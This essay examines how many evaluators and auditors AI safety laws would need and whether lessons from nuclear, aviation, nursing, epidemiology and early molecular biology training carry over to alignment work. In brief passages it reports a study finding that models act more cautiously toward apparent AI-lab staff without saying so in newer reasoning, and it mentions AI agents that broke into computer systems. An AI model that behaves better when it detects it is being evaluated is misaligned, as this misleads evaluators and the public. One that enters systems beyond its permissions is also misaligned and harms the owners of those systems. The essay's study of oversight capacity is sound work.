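6 × (3 × 8 × 6 + 5 × 8) = 1,104 person-weeks.

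At 44 working weeks a year, that is about 25 full-time staff. This is a staffing standard, like the rule for reactor crews. The law sets how often the work happens, but the team sizes are assumptions, and the estimate depends heavily on them.

| Assumptions for six developers | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audits only, as in Illinois | 240 | 5 |
| Audits plus three evaluations per developer | 1,104 | 25 |
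| The same, but each developer has three models that need separate evaluations | 2,832 | 64 |
| Audits plus three evaluations per developer, each by 2 people for 3 weeks | 348 | 8 |
| Audits by 20 people instead of 5, plus three evaluations per developer | 1,824 | 41 |

The row with the smallest evaluation teams takes its team size from the test of OpenAI's monitoring system. That test examined one safeguard, so a full evaluation of catastrophic risk would probably need more people.

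The larger audit team follows from an argument by Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. If a developer has 20 distinct roles, an audit team of five is too small.

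These averages also don't show peak demand. If all six developers' evaluations came due at the same time, the work would need 48 evaluators, although 25 staff would be enough over the year. A regulator could avoid this by staggering the deadlines.

None of this shows that eight people in six weeks would find a dangerous fault. The NRC requires a company with a new reactor design to show that its proposed crew can cope with a simulated accident. A regulator could test AI evaluators similarly by asking a developer to hide several known faults in a model and its records, then counting how many the evaluators find. If they missed most of them, the regulator could require a larger team or more time.

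The totals are small compared with the thousands of people who finish AI safety fellowships each year, but large compared with the number of experienced evaluators. Twenty-five people would be more than two-thirds of METR's staff in August, and 64 would be nearly twice as many as METR had. METR also does research that no audit law would require. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that continuous auditing was "a really intensive ask" but not insurmountable.

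### Why METR has trouble hiring

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money to grow, but that not enough suitable people were available. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of that interview, says METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

METR has the money and is trying to hire, so its situation is much closer to a labor shortage, as Barnow and colleagues define it, than ISC2's workforce gap was.

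Pay may still be part of the problem. METR's salaries are similar to those at AI companies, but METR can't offer shares, which may be worth more than the salary. Its president, Chris Painter, thinks more AI company employees might join if the government created a clear regulatory system, and that the field could then grow very quickly. His forecast is hopeful, and METR would benefit from such a system, but the forecast is plausible because some people may hesitate to leave an AI company for a job whose influence depends on that company's goodwill.

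The federal proposal's $100 million a year could cover 64 evaluators and their 54 evaluations. Paying the evaluators twice METR's top advertised salary would cost about $64 million. If each evaluation used $400,000 of computing, as the Hugging Face investigation did, that would add about $22 million, for a total of $86 million. A shortage of money therefore needn't stop such a program, at least at this scale.

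More fellowships might not help METR much either. In a 2024 job advertisement, METR asked for leadership, engineering talent and "good research direction". The person hired would have to judge whether a planned evaluation would be informative enough to justify building and running it. People seldom learn to do that in three months. Newcomers can still do useful work on an evaluation, but they need someone with that judgment to tell them which one to build.

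Auditors also have to be independent, so fewer people qualify. *The Auditor* argues that anyone able to check an AI company's work either came from an AI company or could get a job at one. Financial auditors can stay independent more easily, because someone can learn to check a bank's accounts without being able to run a bank.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, has published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could then judge a company while hoping to work there. Closing those gaps would make audits more credible, but it would also exclude some of the few people who can do them. If 100 people were qualified and 40 had worked for one of the developers in the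 past two years, a rule barring those 40 from all audits would leave 60. A narrower rule could bar them only from auditing their former employer, but they might then audit its competitor.

### Inspectors inside the company

Evaluators who visit for six weeks may miss what happens during the rest of the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If each of the six developers in the earlier example took six evaluators, they would need 36 people, one more than METR had in August.

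Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants are a closer one. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees them as the model for the whole idea. The NRC has long stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. They have offices on site, walk around the plant, read the control room's logs and watch tests and repairs. Suppose a plant's license requires a backup pump to deliver 500 gallons a minute. An inspector who sees it deliver 470 during a test can check whether the operators declare it out of service and take the steps the license then requires.

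Nuclear plant inspection works partly because the inspectors answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. Plant owners pay fees to the commission, but they can't choose their inspectors or end an inspection they dislike. METR's position is weaker. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Anthropic can also remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from METR's findings, although Amodei says it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

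In both industries, inspectors can grow too close to the people they work alongside and inspect. Chiodo warns that evaluators who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticize people who have become almost their friends. The NRC limits this risk by moving its resident inspectors to another site after several years. AI companies could rotate evaluators too, but each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems, and the work would need more people.

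A discussion draft in Congress called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That would give the evaluators more of the authority that NRC inspectors have. But the government would probably struggle to match METR's salaries, and many supporters of independent verification organizations think it would be too slow to evaluate such fast-moving technology. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Transformer they were planning a compromise in which the government does some of the work until private auditors have enough staff.

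Besides authority and staff, a nuclear inspector relies on a license that states how much water a pump must deliver. An AI inspector with the same authority and staff would still lack such a standard. An inspector at an AI company can see whether employees followed the company's safety policy, but if the policy only promises "adequate" safeguards, the inspector has to decide what is adequate.

### Where auditors still need research judgment

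The main objection to treating auditors as operational workers is that nobody has settled how to do their job. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), audits are typically assessments against predefined standards, but Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier AI model. Alignment researchers have found that many of their measurements are weak, and auditors have to use some of the same ones.

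In an August study, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who they seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones don't. The difference in caution matters especially to inspectors, because an evaluator working inside an AI company might see better behavior than the public does.

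Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anticipate new problems. An evaluator trained in a standard procedure would still have to decide who was right about a particular model.

The procedures also go out of date. In testimony on AI bills in Massachusetts, the Cato Institute argued that technological change makes evaluation criteria obsolete almost as soon as anyone introduces them. Cato generally opposes regulation, but METR has a similar worry. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities they test are getting harder to measure. METR also asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated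 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, people still have to design new evaluations.

The objection applies to some tasks much more than others. It hardly applies to an auditor in Illinois whose client has promised to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. The auditor can compare the date of the test with the date of the release, and check that both involved the same version of the model. Precise promises make such audits easier, but they give companies a reason to promise only what they can easily prove.

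The Massachusetts risk evaluations face this difficulty much more, because someone has to decide whether a reassuring result means that the model is safe. The audits in the FRONTIER Act would raise the same difficulty, because an auditor can't judge whether a company's practices are good enough without a view about which practices work. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could establish from logs which systems the agents had entered, but explaining why the agents entered them is closer to research. Most security work and most product engineering involve less of this difficulty, except when somebody has to decide what to test the safeguards against.

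A team can divide these tasks among its members. If two of the eight evaluators and one of the five auditors in the earlier example had to be experienced researchers, only 6 of the 25 full-time staff would need that experience. The other 19 could be engineers, security specialists and compliance auditors, who could learn much of the work through a course and some supervised practice. With three models per developer, the number of experienced researchers would rise to 16. They would come from the same small group who supervise newcomers to alignment research, so a law requiring more evaluations could leave that group less time to teach.

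## Which lessons from operational shortages still apply

Air traffic control and nursing attract plenty of applicants but don't have enough people to teach them. Alignment research would have the same problem if new audit laws kept senior researchers too busy to supervise newcomers. Both professions are good precedents on this point, even though their work is operational and looks nothing like research, so the transfer test has to be applied to each lesson separately.

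### Too few teachers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hired 2,028 trainee air traffic controllers in fiscal year 2025, its largest intake since 2008. It also lost 1,460 people to retirement, resignation, failed training and other causes, for a net gain of 568. The FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* calls training capacity "the primary constraint on workforce growth". New controllers need two to three years to qualify. Bloomberg Government's *America's New Air Traffic Control Crisis* (2025) describes academy instructors, mostly retired controllers in their 60s, who increasingly had to work from 7 a.m. to midnight.

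US nursing schools turned away 93,176 qualified applications in 2025, according to the American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Schools of Nursing See Enrollment Increases Across Most Program Levels* (2026). The number of people turned away was smaller, because many apply to several schools. The schools didn't have enough teachers, classrooms, money, or places for students to practice under working nurses. Nearly 17,000 of the applications were for graduate programs. Most full-time teaching jobs require a graduate degree, so turning these applicants away helps prolong the teacher shortage.

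In cybersecurity and nuclear power, trainees need close attention from someone who can already do the job, and training that person takes years. Alignment research is similar, since employers report having too few senior people to supervise newcomers.

The limit can rise if some trainees become teachers. Suppose S supervisors each train k people, and a share p of those people go on to supervise. If no supervisors leave, the next round has

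S × (1 + k × p)

supervisors. With 50 supervisors, four trainees each and a quarter of trainees becoming supervisors, the number doubles every round and reaches 400 after three. If only one trainee in twenty becomes a supervisor, it reaches 86. The number of applicants isn't in the formula at all. A fellowship that wants the field to grow should therefore track how many of its graduates later supervise someone, as well as how many find jobs.

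Alignment can't copy all of the FAA's remedies. The field is too young to have many retired researchers who could teach. The FAA has also approved 11 college programs at 10 schools to give training equivalent to its academy's, which requires an agreed curriculum. But the agency also reports that a bonus persuaded nearly 400 controllers who could have retired to stay. If all of them had left that year instead, the FAA's net gain in controllers would have been below 200. Alignment employers could try similar bonuses, since a field doesn't need settled methods to keep experienced people.

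### Better-paid employers

Nursing schools also lose potential teachers to hospitals and clinics. The AACN's *Nursing Faculty Shortage Fact Sheet* lists competition from clinical employers, tight budgets and an aging faculty among the causes of the shortage. The same thing happens wherever another employer pays more for the skills a teacher needs.

Pay also limits hiring in alignment. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that small AI safety organizations can't match the salaries of big technology companies, so they look for people who care about more than pay. A government institute with a fixed pay scale has even less room to raise salaries.

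Suppose a public institute has 20 evaluators, loses five a year to AI companies, and needs a year to train each replacement. At any time, a quarter of its staff will still be learning, and some of the others will be teaching them.

A move that hurts one employer may not hurt the whole field. A nurse who leaves a nursing school for a clinic stops teaching, but a researcher who leaves a nonprofit for an AI company's safety team may continue the same research and supervise more people. The loss is more serious when an auditor joins an AI company, because auditors have to stay independent.

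### Why employers turn newcomers away

Employers in both cybersecurity and alignment report shortages but hire few beginners. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic* reports that 67% of respondents to ISC2's 2024 survey said they were short of staff, and quotes ISC2's warning about "a concerning shortage of entry points for new talent".

Lack of money explains part of the skills shortage in cybersecurity. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 29% of respondents said their teams lacked skills because they didn't have the budget to hire enough people, and another 10% said they could find the right people but couldn't afford them. But 30% said they couldn't find people with the skills, and a quarter said they lacked the time or resources to train their staff.

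In alignment, the main obstacle for beginners is the shortage of supervisors. If a donor or finance department offers to pay one more salary, a security manager who has a senior analyst with time to spare can hire a beginner, but a research director whose senior staff are all overloaded will hire someone experienced or nobody. Subsidizing junior salaries would therefore help the security manager but not the research director. Some large alignment organizations lack only permission to hire, so a donor would need to ask each employer which problem it has.

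Neither explanation fits experienced people very well. Interviews in 2026 covered 18 experienced professionals who were trying to join AI safety organizations and 7 people who led or recruited for them. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law, government and operations, and most were not looking for research jobs. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 eventually felt unable to keep trying.

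Someone who has managed teams for 15 years needs less supervision than a beginner, so a shortage of supervisors is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The interviews suggest that organizations also have trouble judging outsiders' experience. Three organizations said they struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that partly tested whether candidates had attended the right events, joined the right programs and learned the vocabulary.

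The number of applications makes this worse. One organization received 670 for a single job. Reading them would take about 56 hours at five minutes each, or less than 6 hours at 30 seconds each. An employer with that many to read has a strong reason to rely on familiar names and programs.

Employers may have good reasons to be cautious, though. One organization found that candidates with impressive resumes did surprisingly badly when it tried them out on real work. The interviews can't show how many good candidates employers miss, because they came mostly from people who had responded to an earlier article about hiring problems, and people who changed careers easily were probably underrepresented.

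### When the jobs disappear during training

The job market for American physicists shows the risk of choosing a long course of training because employers are currently hiring. Physics Today (2018) gives figures from a service the American Institute of Physics ran to match physicists with jobs.

| Year | Jobs listed | Physicists looking | Physicists per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 514 | 449 | 0.9 |
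| 1968 | 253 | 989 | 3.9 |
| 1971 | 53 | 1,053 | 19.9 |

A student who began a six-year doctorate in 1965 would have graduated into the 1971 job market. The service covered only part of that market, but experienced physicists were struggling too. In a survey of 202 who had used the service to look for new jobs in 1970, close to 40% had left physics (Europhysics News, 1971).

Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012) traces the crash to several causes. The Defense Department had supported nearly all physics graduate students since the war, but it began to doubt that university research was worth the money. Relations with the Soviet Union improved, the economy weakened, and the government cut spending on defense and education. By 1980 the number of physics doctorates awarded each year had fallen 47% from its peak, compared with 8% across all fields.

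Long training can produce a surplus even if demand never falls. Suppose a field has 300 vacancies, and 100 people start training every year as long as vacancies remain. If training takes one year, three groups start and fill all the vacancies. If it takes five years, the vacancies aren't all filled until the end of the seventh year. By then 700 people have started training, and 400 of them will find no vacancy. Kaiser describes a more elaborate economic model of this kind, in which rising wages attract too many students and the resulting surplus pushes wages down again. Economists have never been able to use that model to predict the supply of and demand for US scientists accurately.

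Alignment research is similarly vulnerable because it has a few large funders and AI may soon change the demand for researchers. Doctoral students face the greatest risk, though many could use their machine learning skills elsewhere.

After the crash, many physicists took temporary postdoctoral jobs because they couldn't find permanent ones. In 2004, 67% of new physics PhDs said they would take a postdoc, according to Physics Today. Alignment researchers who can't find permanent jobs could similarly take repeated fellowships. A program that counts a second fellowship as a successful placement might not notice that permanent jobs were disappearing.

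The risk is smaller for operational AI safety jobs. A security engineer can work in many industries, and an accountant who audits AI companies can go back to other clients. But someone who trains specifically to carry out evaluations under a proposed law could find that the law never passes.

### Headcount targets

The physics boom also shows how a headcount comparison can mislead. In the 1950s, Nicholas DeWitt, a researcher at Harvard, compared American and Soviet degrees in science and engineering and warned about problems with the statistics. Officials, physicists and journalists repeated his finding that the Soviet Union produced "two to three times" as many graduates, but left out the warnings. Kaiser points out that the ratio was correct only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, excluding science and mathematics. In physics, the United States was ahead by two to one.

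After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, lawmakers used the supposed gap, which rested on a bad comparison, to help pass the National Defense Education Act. The resulting expansion was very large. In its first four years the act funded about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when US universities awarded only about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences.

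The FAA has a much better basis for a target, because it knows which control positions it has to fill. Even so, CNN's Cooper reported that the agency had lowered its target from 14,633 certified controllers to 12,563. The FAA attributes its new figure to a revised "availability factor", which allows for leave, training and other time away from controlling traffic. The factor fell from 2.14 to 1.87. If the old target used the old factor throughout, this change alone would lower it to

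14,633 × 1.87 / 2.14 ≈ 12,787,

which is nearly nine-tenths of the reduction.

Critics can check the FAA's assumption against how controllers spend their time, but nobody could check an alignment research target this way, because there is no set of positions to calculate it from. A target could also encourage programs to pursue whatever is easiest to count. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* notes that programs can easily count applications, completed fellowships and placements, but that it is harder to see what happens to people later.

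A staffing target for operational jobs is reasonable if a law or contract fixes the workload. ISC2's workforce gap is a poor model even for these jobs, because it is based on how many people employers would like to have.

### Certificates and conversion courses

Even when a job is clearly defined, someone has to check that an exam predicts who will do it well. The FAA gives applicants an aptitude test, but the GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the agency had not used the scores to study why so many applicants and trainees fail to qualify. The GAO's analysis suggested the scores might be related to later success.

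Alignment programs could record applicants' entry test results and compare them with the quality of their work five years later. They currently have neither this evidence nor an agreed standard for good work, so the lesson of certifying workers does not transfer to alignment researchers.

One of the experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 suggested a different precedent, the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Applicants from any graduate field took one national assessment of their ability to write, analyze a problem, make recommendations and work with others. Any federal agency could then hire those who passed, and fellows had two paid years to find out whether the job suited them.

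This worked within a single government. AI safety organizations would first have to agree to accept one another's test. That seems feasible for jobs in operations or program management, since these jobs require much the same basic skills at each organization. A shared test would spare applicants from repeating similar exercises for every employer, but it wouldn't show whether someone could choose a good research question.

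Short conversion courses work when recruits already have most of the skills they need and can learn the rest quickly. Even in an operational field, people who have done the same job elsewhere don't always meet those conditions. The FAA says about 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 air traffic controllers in training in April 2026 were already certified but had moved and were learning the work of a new facility.

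Someone moving into alignment research usually has more to learn, including research judgment, than an air traffic controller who transfers to a new facility and must learn its airspace. A short course may be a useful first step, but it isn't enough preparation for research on its own.

A security engineer who joins an AI company is in a better position, because most of the job is familiar. It is less clear how easily managers and operations staff can make the move. Several people at AI safety organizations thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about the field in weeks, but someone who had run an AI safety group doubted this unless the newcomer got a lot of individual mentoring. According to *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, the closest thing to an entry program for mid-career professionals was a workshop that might never run again. A small,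 cheap trial could compare people who took a short course with similar people who went straight into the job.

### Two years of supervised service

The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) combines a short course with long supervised practice. Alexander Langmuir founded it in 1951, after the start of the Korean War, at what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its first purpose was to give early warning of biological attacks. Schultz and Schaffner (2015), in *Alexander Duncan Langmuir*, write that Langmuir wanted people to learn field epidemiology in the field, and believed that capable people would do well if given hard problems and supportive supervision.

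New Epidemic Intelligence Service officers take about four weeks of classes, then spend the rest of their two years at the CDC or a health department. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* puts the classroom share at about 5%. All officers must take part in a field investigation, evaluate a system for tracking disease, analyze data and present their own work.

In 1955, children given the new polio vaccine began developing polio. Langmuir's staff tracked the cases and found within days that they came from one manufacturer's vaccine. The officers were young, but they had a question with a definite answer and a method for finding it. In outline, they could list the cases, find out whose vaccine each patient had received, and compare the manufacturers.

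Many graduates of the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) have gone on to senior jobs. Winquist and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*, identified 353 people who had held any of five kinds of leadership post and found that 185 of them, or 52%, were EIS alumni. That share is slightly inflated because it includes 78 field officers whose posts the CDC funds itself, 70 of whom were alumni. Alumni held 35% of the state epidemiologist posts studied.

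The evaluators, most of whom worked for the CDC, had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how much the Epidemic Intelligence Service improved its officers. The program is also selective. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) reports that the program chose the 47 officers in that year's class from 340 applicants. A good record doesn't guarantee steady growth either. The two classes in service fell from 172 officers in CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update* to 95 two years later.

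The EIS relies on real problems, experienced supervisors and methods they already trust. AI safety has plenty of real problems. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, a trainee could learn to preserve the logs and reconstruct what the agent did, and a supervisor could check the work. EIS-style training suits this kind of incident response, and routine evaluation, better than it suits alignment research, which has fewer settled methods.

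An AI version of the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) would still need supervisors. If it took 40 new trainees a year for two-year placements, it would have 80 at once and need 40 supervisors, at two trainees each. Starting with 10 trainees a year would reduce that to 10 supervisors. Many EIS supervisors are former officers, so the AI program could ease its supervisor shortage over time if enough of its graduates stayed to teach.

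The table gives a verdict on each lesson for alignment research and for operational AI safety jobs, such as security, auditing and incident response.

| Lesson | Feature it requires | Alignment research | Operational AI safety jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of teachers limits how many people a field can train | Trainees need close attention from experienced people | Holds | Holds, though courses can teach more of the work |
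| Better-paid employers draw specialists away | Another employer wants the same skills and pays more | Holds, but the person may continue the same research | Holds, and matters most for independent auditors |
| Employers report shortages but hire few beginners | Money, supervision or the means to judge applicants is scarce | Holds, but the main cause for beginners is supervision | Holds, but the cause varies by employer |
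| Demand can fall while people are training | Training is long and demand can change quickly | Holds, especially for doctorates | Holds in part, since courses are shorter and many skills are useful elsewhere |
| Supervised service builds a response workforce | Real cases, experienced supervisors and trusted methods | Holds in part, where methods are settled | Holds for incident response and routine evaluation, if there are enough supervisors |
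| Headcount targets guide expansion | A defined workload | Fails | Holds where a law or contract fixes the workload |
| Certification drives improve hiring | An exam that predicts performance | Fails for now | Holds for security; possible for narrow testing and audit jobs |
| Short conversion courses fill vacancies | Recruits already have most of the skills | Fails as a complete route into research | Holds for security engineers; worth a trial for managers and operations staff |

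## Fields that trained people before their methods were settled

Nuclear power today has a syllabus, an exam and a staffing rule, but in 1946 nobody could have listed an operator's tasks because nobody had built a nuclear power plant. Alignment research may have more in common with the nuclear engineering of that time, or with molecular biology in the same decade. Both fields started training people while researchers still disagreed about basic questions, and both succeeded.

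### The schools at Oak Ridge

At the end of the Second World War, most people who understood reactors worked at the secret sites that had developed the atomic bomb, such as Clinton Laboratories (now Oak Ridge National Laboratory) in Tennessee. Its new research director, the physicist Eugene Wigner, complained that the laboratories had been living off old fundamental knowledge, and in 1946 he opened a training school there. The historian Sean Johnston puts attendance at about fifty people from industry, universities and the military (Johnston, 2009, *Implanting a Discipline*).

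The teachers had started and sustained chain reactions during the war, but they didn't know which kind of reactor could power a ship or a city. ORNL Review's *High-Flux Years* describes several designs that the laboratory's staff were studying at once. The company running the laboratory favored the Daniels Pile, a bed of uranium pebbles cooled by helium, but nobody ever built it, so a student who specialized in it would have chosen badly. Wigner preferred a reactor for testing materials. His team first planned to use heavy water in it, then switched to ordinary water, and the result became a forerunner of the reactors that now drive submarines and generate most nuclear electricity.

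The school's best-known student was Captain Hyman Rickover, whom the US Navy sent with a small group to find out whether a reactor could power a ship. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, Rickover and the nuclear Navy*, Rickover used to say that he was an idiot and that his teachers should treat him like one. Between them, the group's members took every course, attended every lecture and wrote a report on each. In November 1946 Rickover estimated that a ship's reactor would take five to eight years to build. The Navy launched the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, in 1954.

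The school closed in 1947, when the company left. Its successor, the Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology, opened in 1950 and taught classified material that universities couldn't. It began with 46 students, all sponsored by the government, and had 81 two years later. About half a dozen of the teachers were physicists from Wigner's wartime group. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology* reports that the school ran 12-month programs and that its graduates played key roles in building the *Nautilus* and the first full-scale American nuclear power station.

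The teachers began by standardizing an account of what they already knew. Two authors turned the school's lectures into *Pile Theory*, a 71-page text on how reactors work, and a longer book by Glasstone and Edlund soon replaced it. That book was widely used and became a rough standard of competence before anyone had agreed on a degree. By 1960 a university could advertise for a lecturer who knew reactor analysis "at the Glasstone and Edlund level".

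Agreement on what a nuclear engineering degree should cover took much longer. In 1955 a University of Illinois representative warned that the field lacked even tacit agreement about what counted as adequate preparation. He also complained that government laboratories and contractors had hired the few people who could have taught it. Four years later, a professor at Wayne State University wrote that even the field's "fundamental constants" might change from day to day. A study that two professional societies began in 1960, years after the *Nautilus* went to sea, set out what a nuclear engineer should learn.

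Today's licensed operators came even later. Companies couldn't own power reactors until Congress ended the government's monopoly in 1954, and plants adopted their task-based training only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Oak Ridge school had closed long before then. Physics Today's *Reactor school closes* (1965) reports that the school had taught more than a thousand people and closed partly because universities could now provide the training.

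### Three weeks with bacterial viruses

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. One phage enters a bacterium, and half an hour later about 200 come out. In the early 1940s nobody knew how phages copied themselves, and biologists had not agreed on what genes were made of. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, hoped phages were simple enough to provide the answer.

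Delbrück and his colleagues had trouble comparing their results because most of them worked on phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If one team's phage burst its host in 20 minutes and another's took 40, the two teams might have used different methods or had different viruses. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) describes how Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty" in about 1944. Researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of *E. coli*. They could do this without agreeing on any theory of the gene.

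Standard materials had a drawback. In 1945, a researcher at Cold Spring Harbor, the Long Island laboratory where the phage group met each summer, noted that people tended to throw out "difficult" viruses that grew poorly under standard conditions. The researcher tried to grow one anyway, but it was sensitive to salt and nutrients, and after a summer's work most of its properties were still unknown.

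Delbrück began teaching a course there that July, which Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) recorded in almost enough detail for someone to repeat it. He and two assistants taught six students, ranging from a graduate student to a professor of bacteriology, for three weeks. Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, basic calculus and exponential functions. The students did experiments on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and interpreted their results on the days in between.

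The basic technique was the plaque assay, a way of counting viruses too small to see. A student dilutes a liquid containing phages, spreads a little of it over a layer of bacteria, and waits. Each phage kills the bacteria around it and leaves a clear spot, called a plaque. If the student diluted the liquid ten million times, and a tenth of a milliliter left 50 plaques, the original contained

50 × 10<sup>7</sup> / 0.1 = 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> phages per milliliter.

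Later in the course, students used these counts to measure how phages multiply. They infected bacteria and took samples every few minutes. The count stayed level while the phages were copying themselves inside the cells, then jumped when the cells burst. A jump from 100 plaques to 20,000 would mean each infected cell had released about 200 phages. The students did a rough version first and a precise one the following week.

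Some students stayed on for small research projects. Two students and an assistant spent the summer testing whether a desk-sized electron microscope could show the shapes of phages. At most 5% of their pictures were usable, and they concluded that the microscope was unsuitable. Beginners had answered a useful question within weeks, and everyone could see from the pictures that they were right.

Delbrück's phage course ran every year for 26 years and taught more than 400 people. He was the main instructor for only the first three years, so other people could evidently teach it. At least 30 of the roughly 130 students in the first ten courses became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used phages to show that the virus's genes are made of DNA. The group's standards also changed as results came in. According to *Genomes of the T4-related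 bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution*, researchers moved from T2 to T4 largely because two major studies had used T4 and one of those teams freely shared its collection of mutants.

### Whether the courses caused the progress

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) noted that many distinguished biologists had taken a course there before making their famous discoveries, and believed that they had often learned there "what was important to do". If so, the courses taught some research judgment as well as technique. But the laboratory was describing its own courses, and in the same report it stressed the importance of choosing bright students. The 30 successful alumni had chosen to spend three weeks of their summer on phages, so many of them might have ended up in the field anyway.

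The course may also have followed progress that was already under way. *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means* quotes the phage researcher Gunther Stent, who thought the plaque assay had probably done more for the field than any other single factor. Researchers had been using the assay since the 1910s. The growth experiment dated from the late 1930s, and Delbrück and Salvador Luria had published their work on bacterial mutations in 1943. Delbrück was therefore teaching methods that worked, even though nobody knew what a gene was.

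Britain's nuclear program is a rough check on how much the Oak Ridge schools mattered. Christopher Hinton, who ran the country's industrial atomic program, refused to treat nuclear power as a separate technology. He staffed his projects with mechanical, chemical, civil and electrical engineers who learned about reactors on the job. Britain opened a 12-week reactor school in 1955, only a year before it opened the Calder Hall power station, so the school can't have trained many of the station's designers. Britain still built a large nuclear power station slightly earlier than the United States did.

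This shows that a country could build working reactors without first creating a new profession. It doesn't show that the American schools were useless, because British engineers could also draw on wartime experience, and Calder Hall used a different kind of reactor from the *Nautilus*. Britain's nuclear specialists remained hard to classify. According to *Forming a critical mass of experts* (2012), Physics World's review of *The Neutron's Children*, physicists in the nuclear industry had recently tried to form their own professional group and first had to explain how it differed from two existing ones.

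A deeper problem is that people remember the fields that succeeded. If 20 of 40 young fields set up an intensive course, and four fields flourish with a course and four without, the courses made no difference. But historians will write about the eight successes, and four of those histories will include an inspiring course. Hardly anyone will write about the 16 courses in fields that failed. A reader looking for a precedent for training people early will find four good ones and no counterexamples.

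Even fields that succeeded trained some people on projects that failed and were forgotten. The Daniels Pile, one of those failures, employed a whole division of engineers. An American professor who started a nuclear engineering program had learned about reactor control while working on a nuclear-powered bomber that never flew. His knowledge was still useful because reactors turned out to be valuable for something else. People who train in an unsuccessful approach to alignment might also find another use for what they learned, but they can't count on it.

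### Psychology's trained researchers

Psychology is a useful case because it had established doctorates, thousands of professors and peer-reviewed journals, all of which the early nuclear engineers lacked. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, which tested how reliable the field's results were.

The group repeated 100 studies published in 2008 in three leading psychology journals. Each team chose one key result from one study, asked the original researchers for their materials and advice, and used a sample large enough to probably detect an effect of the size originally reported. It also wrote down its plan before collecting data, so that it couldn't change the analysis afterwards to get a better result.

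Of the original studies, 97 had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that would be unlikely if there were no real effect. Only 35 of them, or 36%, were significant when the studies were repeated. If all the original effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have been significant again. On average, the effects in the repeated studies were half their original size.

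A failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was wrong. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) objected that some teams had changed the studies in ways that might matter, such as using a very different group of participants. They pointed out that about 60% of the replications succeeded when the original researchers had endorsed the new design, compared with 15% of the others. The endorsed designs may have been better, or researchers who doubted their own results may have been less willing to endorse a new test. Even 60% is far below the rate that the original papers had led readers to expect.

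One likely cause was a habit that many psychologists considered normal, which was to measure several things and report whichever gave a significant result. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 200 are true. With one careful test each, they might confirm 160 of the true ideas and, at the usual 5% error rate, wrongly confirm 40 of the 800 false ones. Then 80% of their positive results are right. If they instead measure five separate things for each idea, the chance that a false idea passes at least one test is

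1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 23%.

They would now wrongly confirm about 181 false ideas. Even if they also confirmed all 200 true ones, just over half of their positive results would be right. Training twice as many people to work this way would double both the true and the false findings, and readers would be no better at telling them apart.

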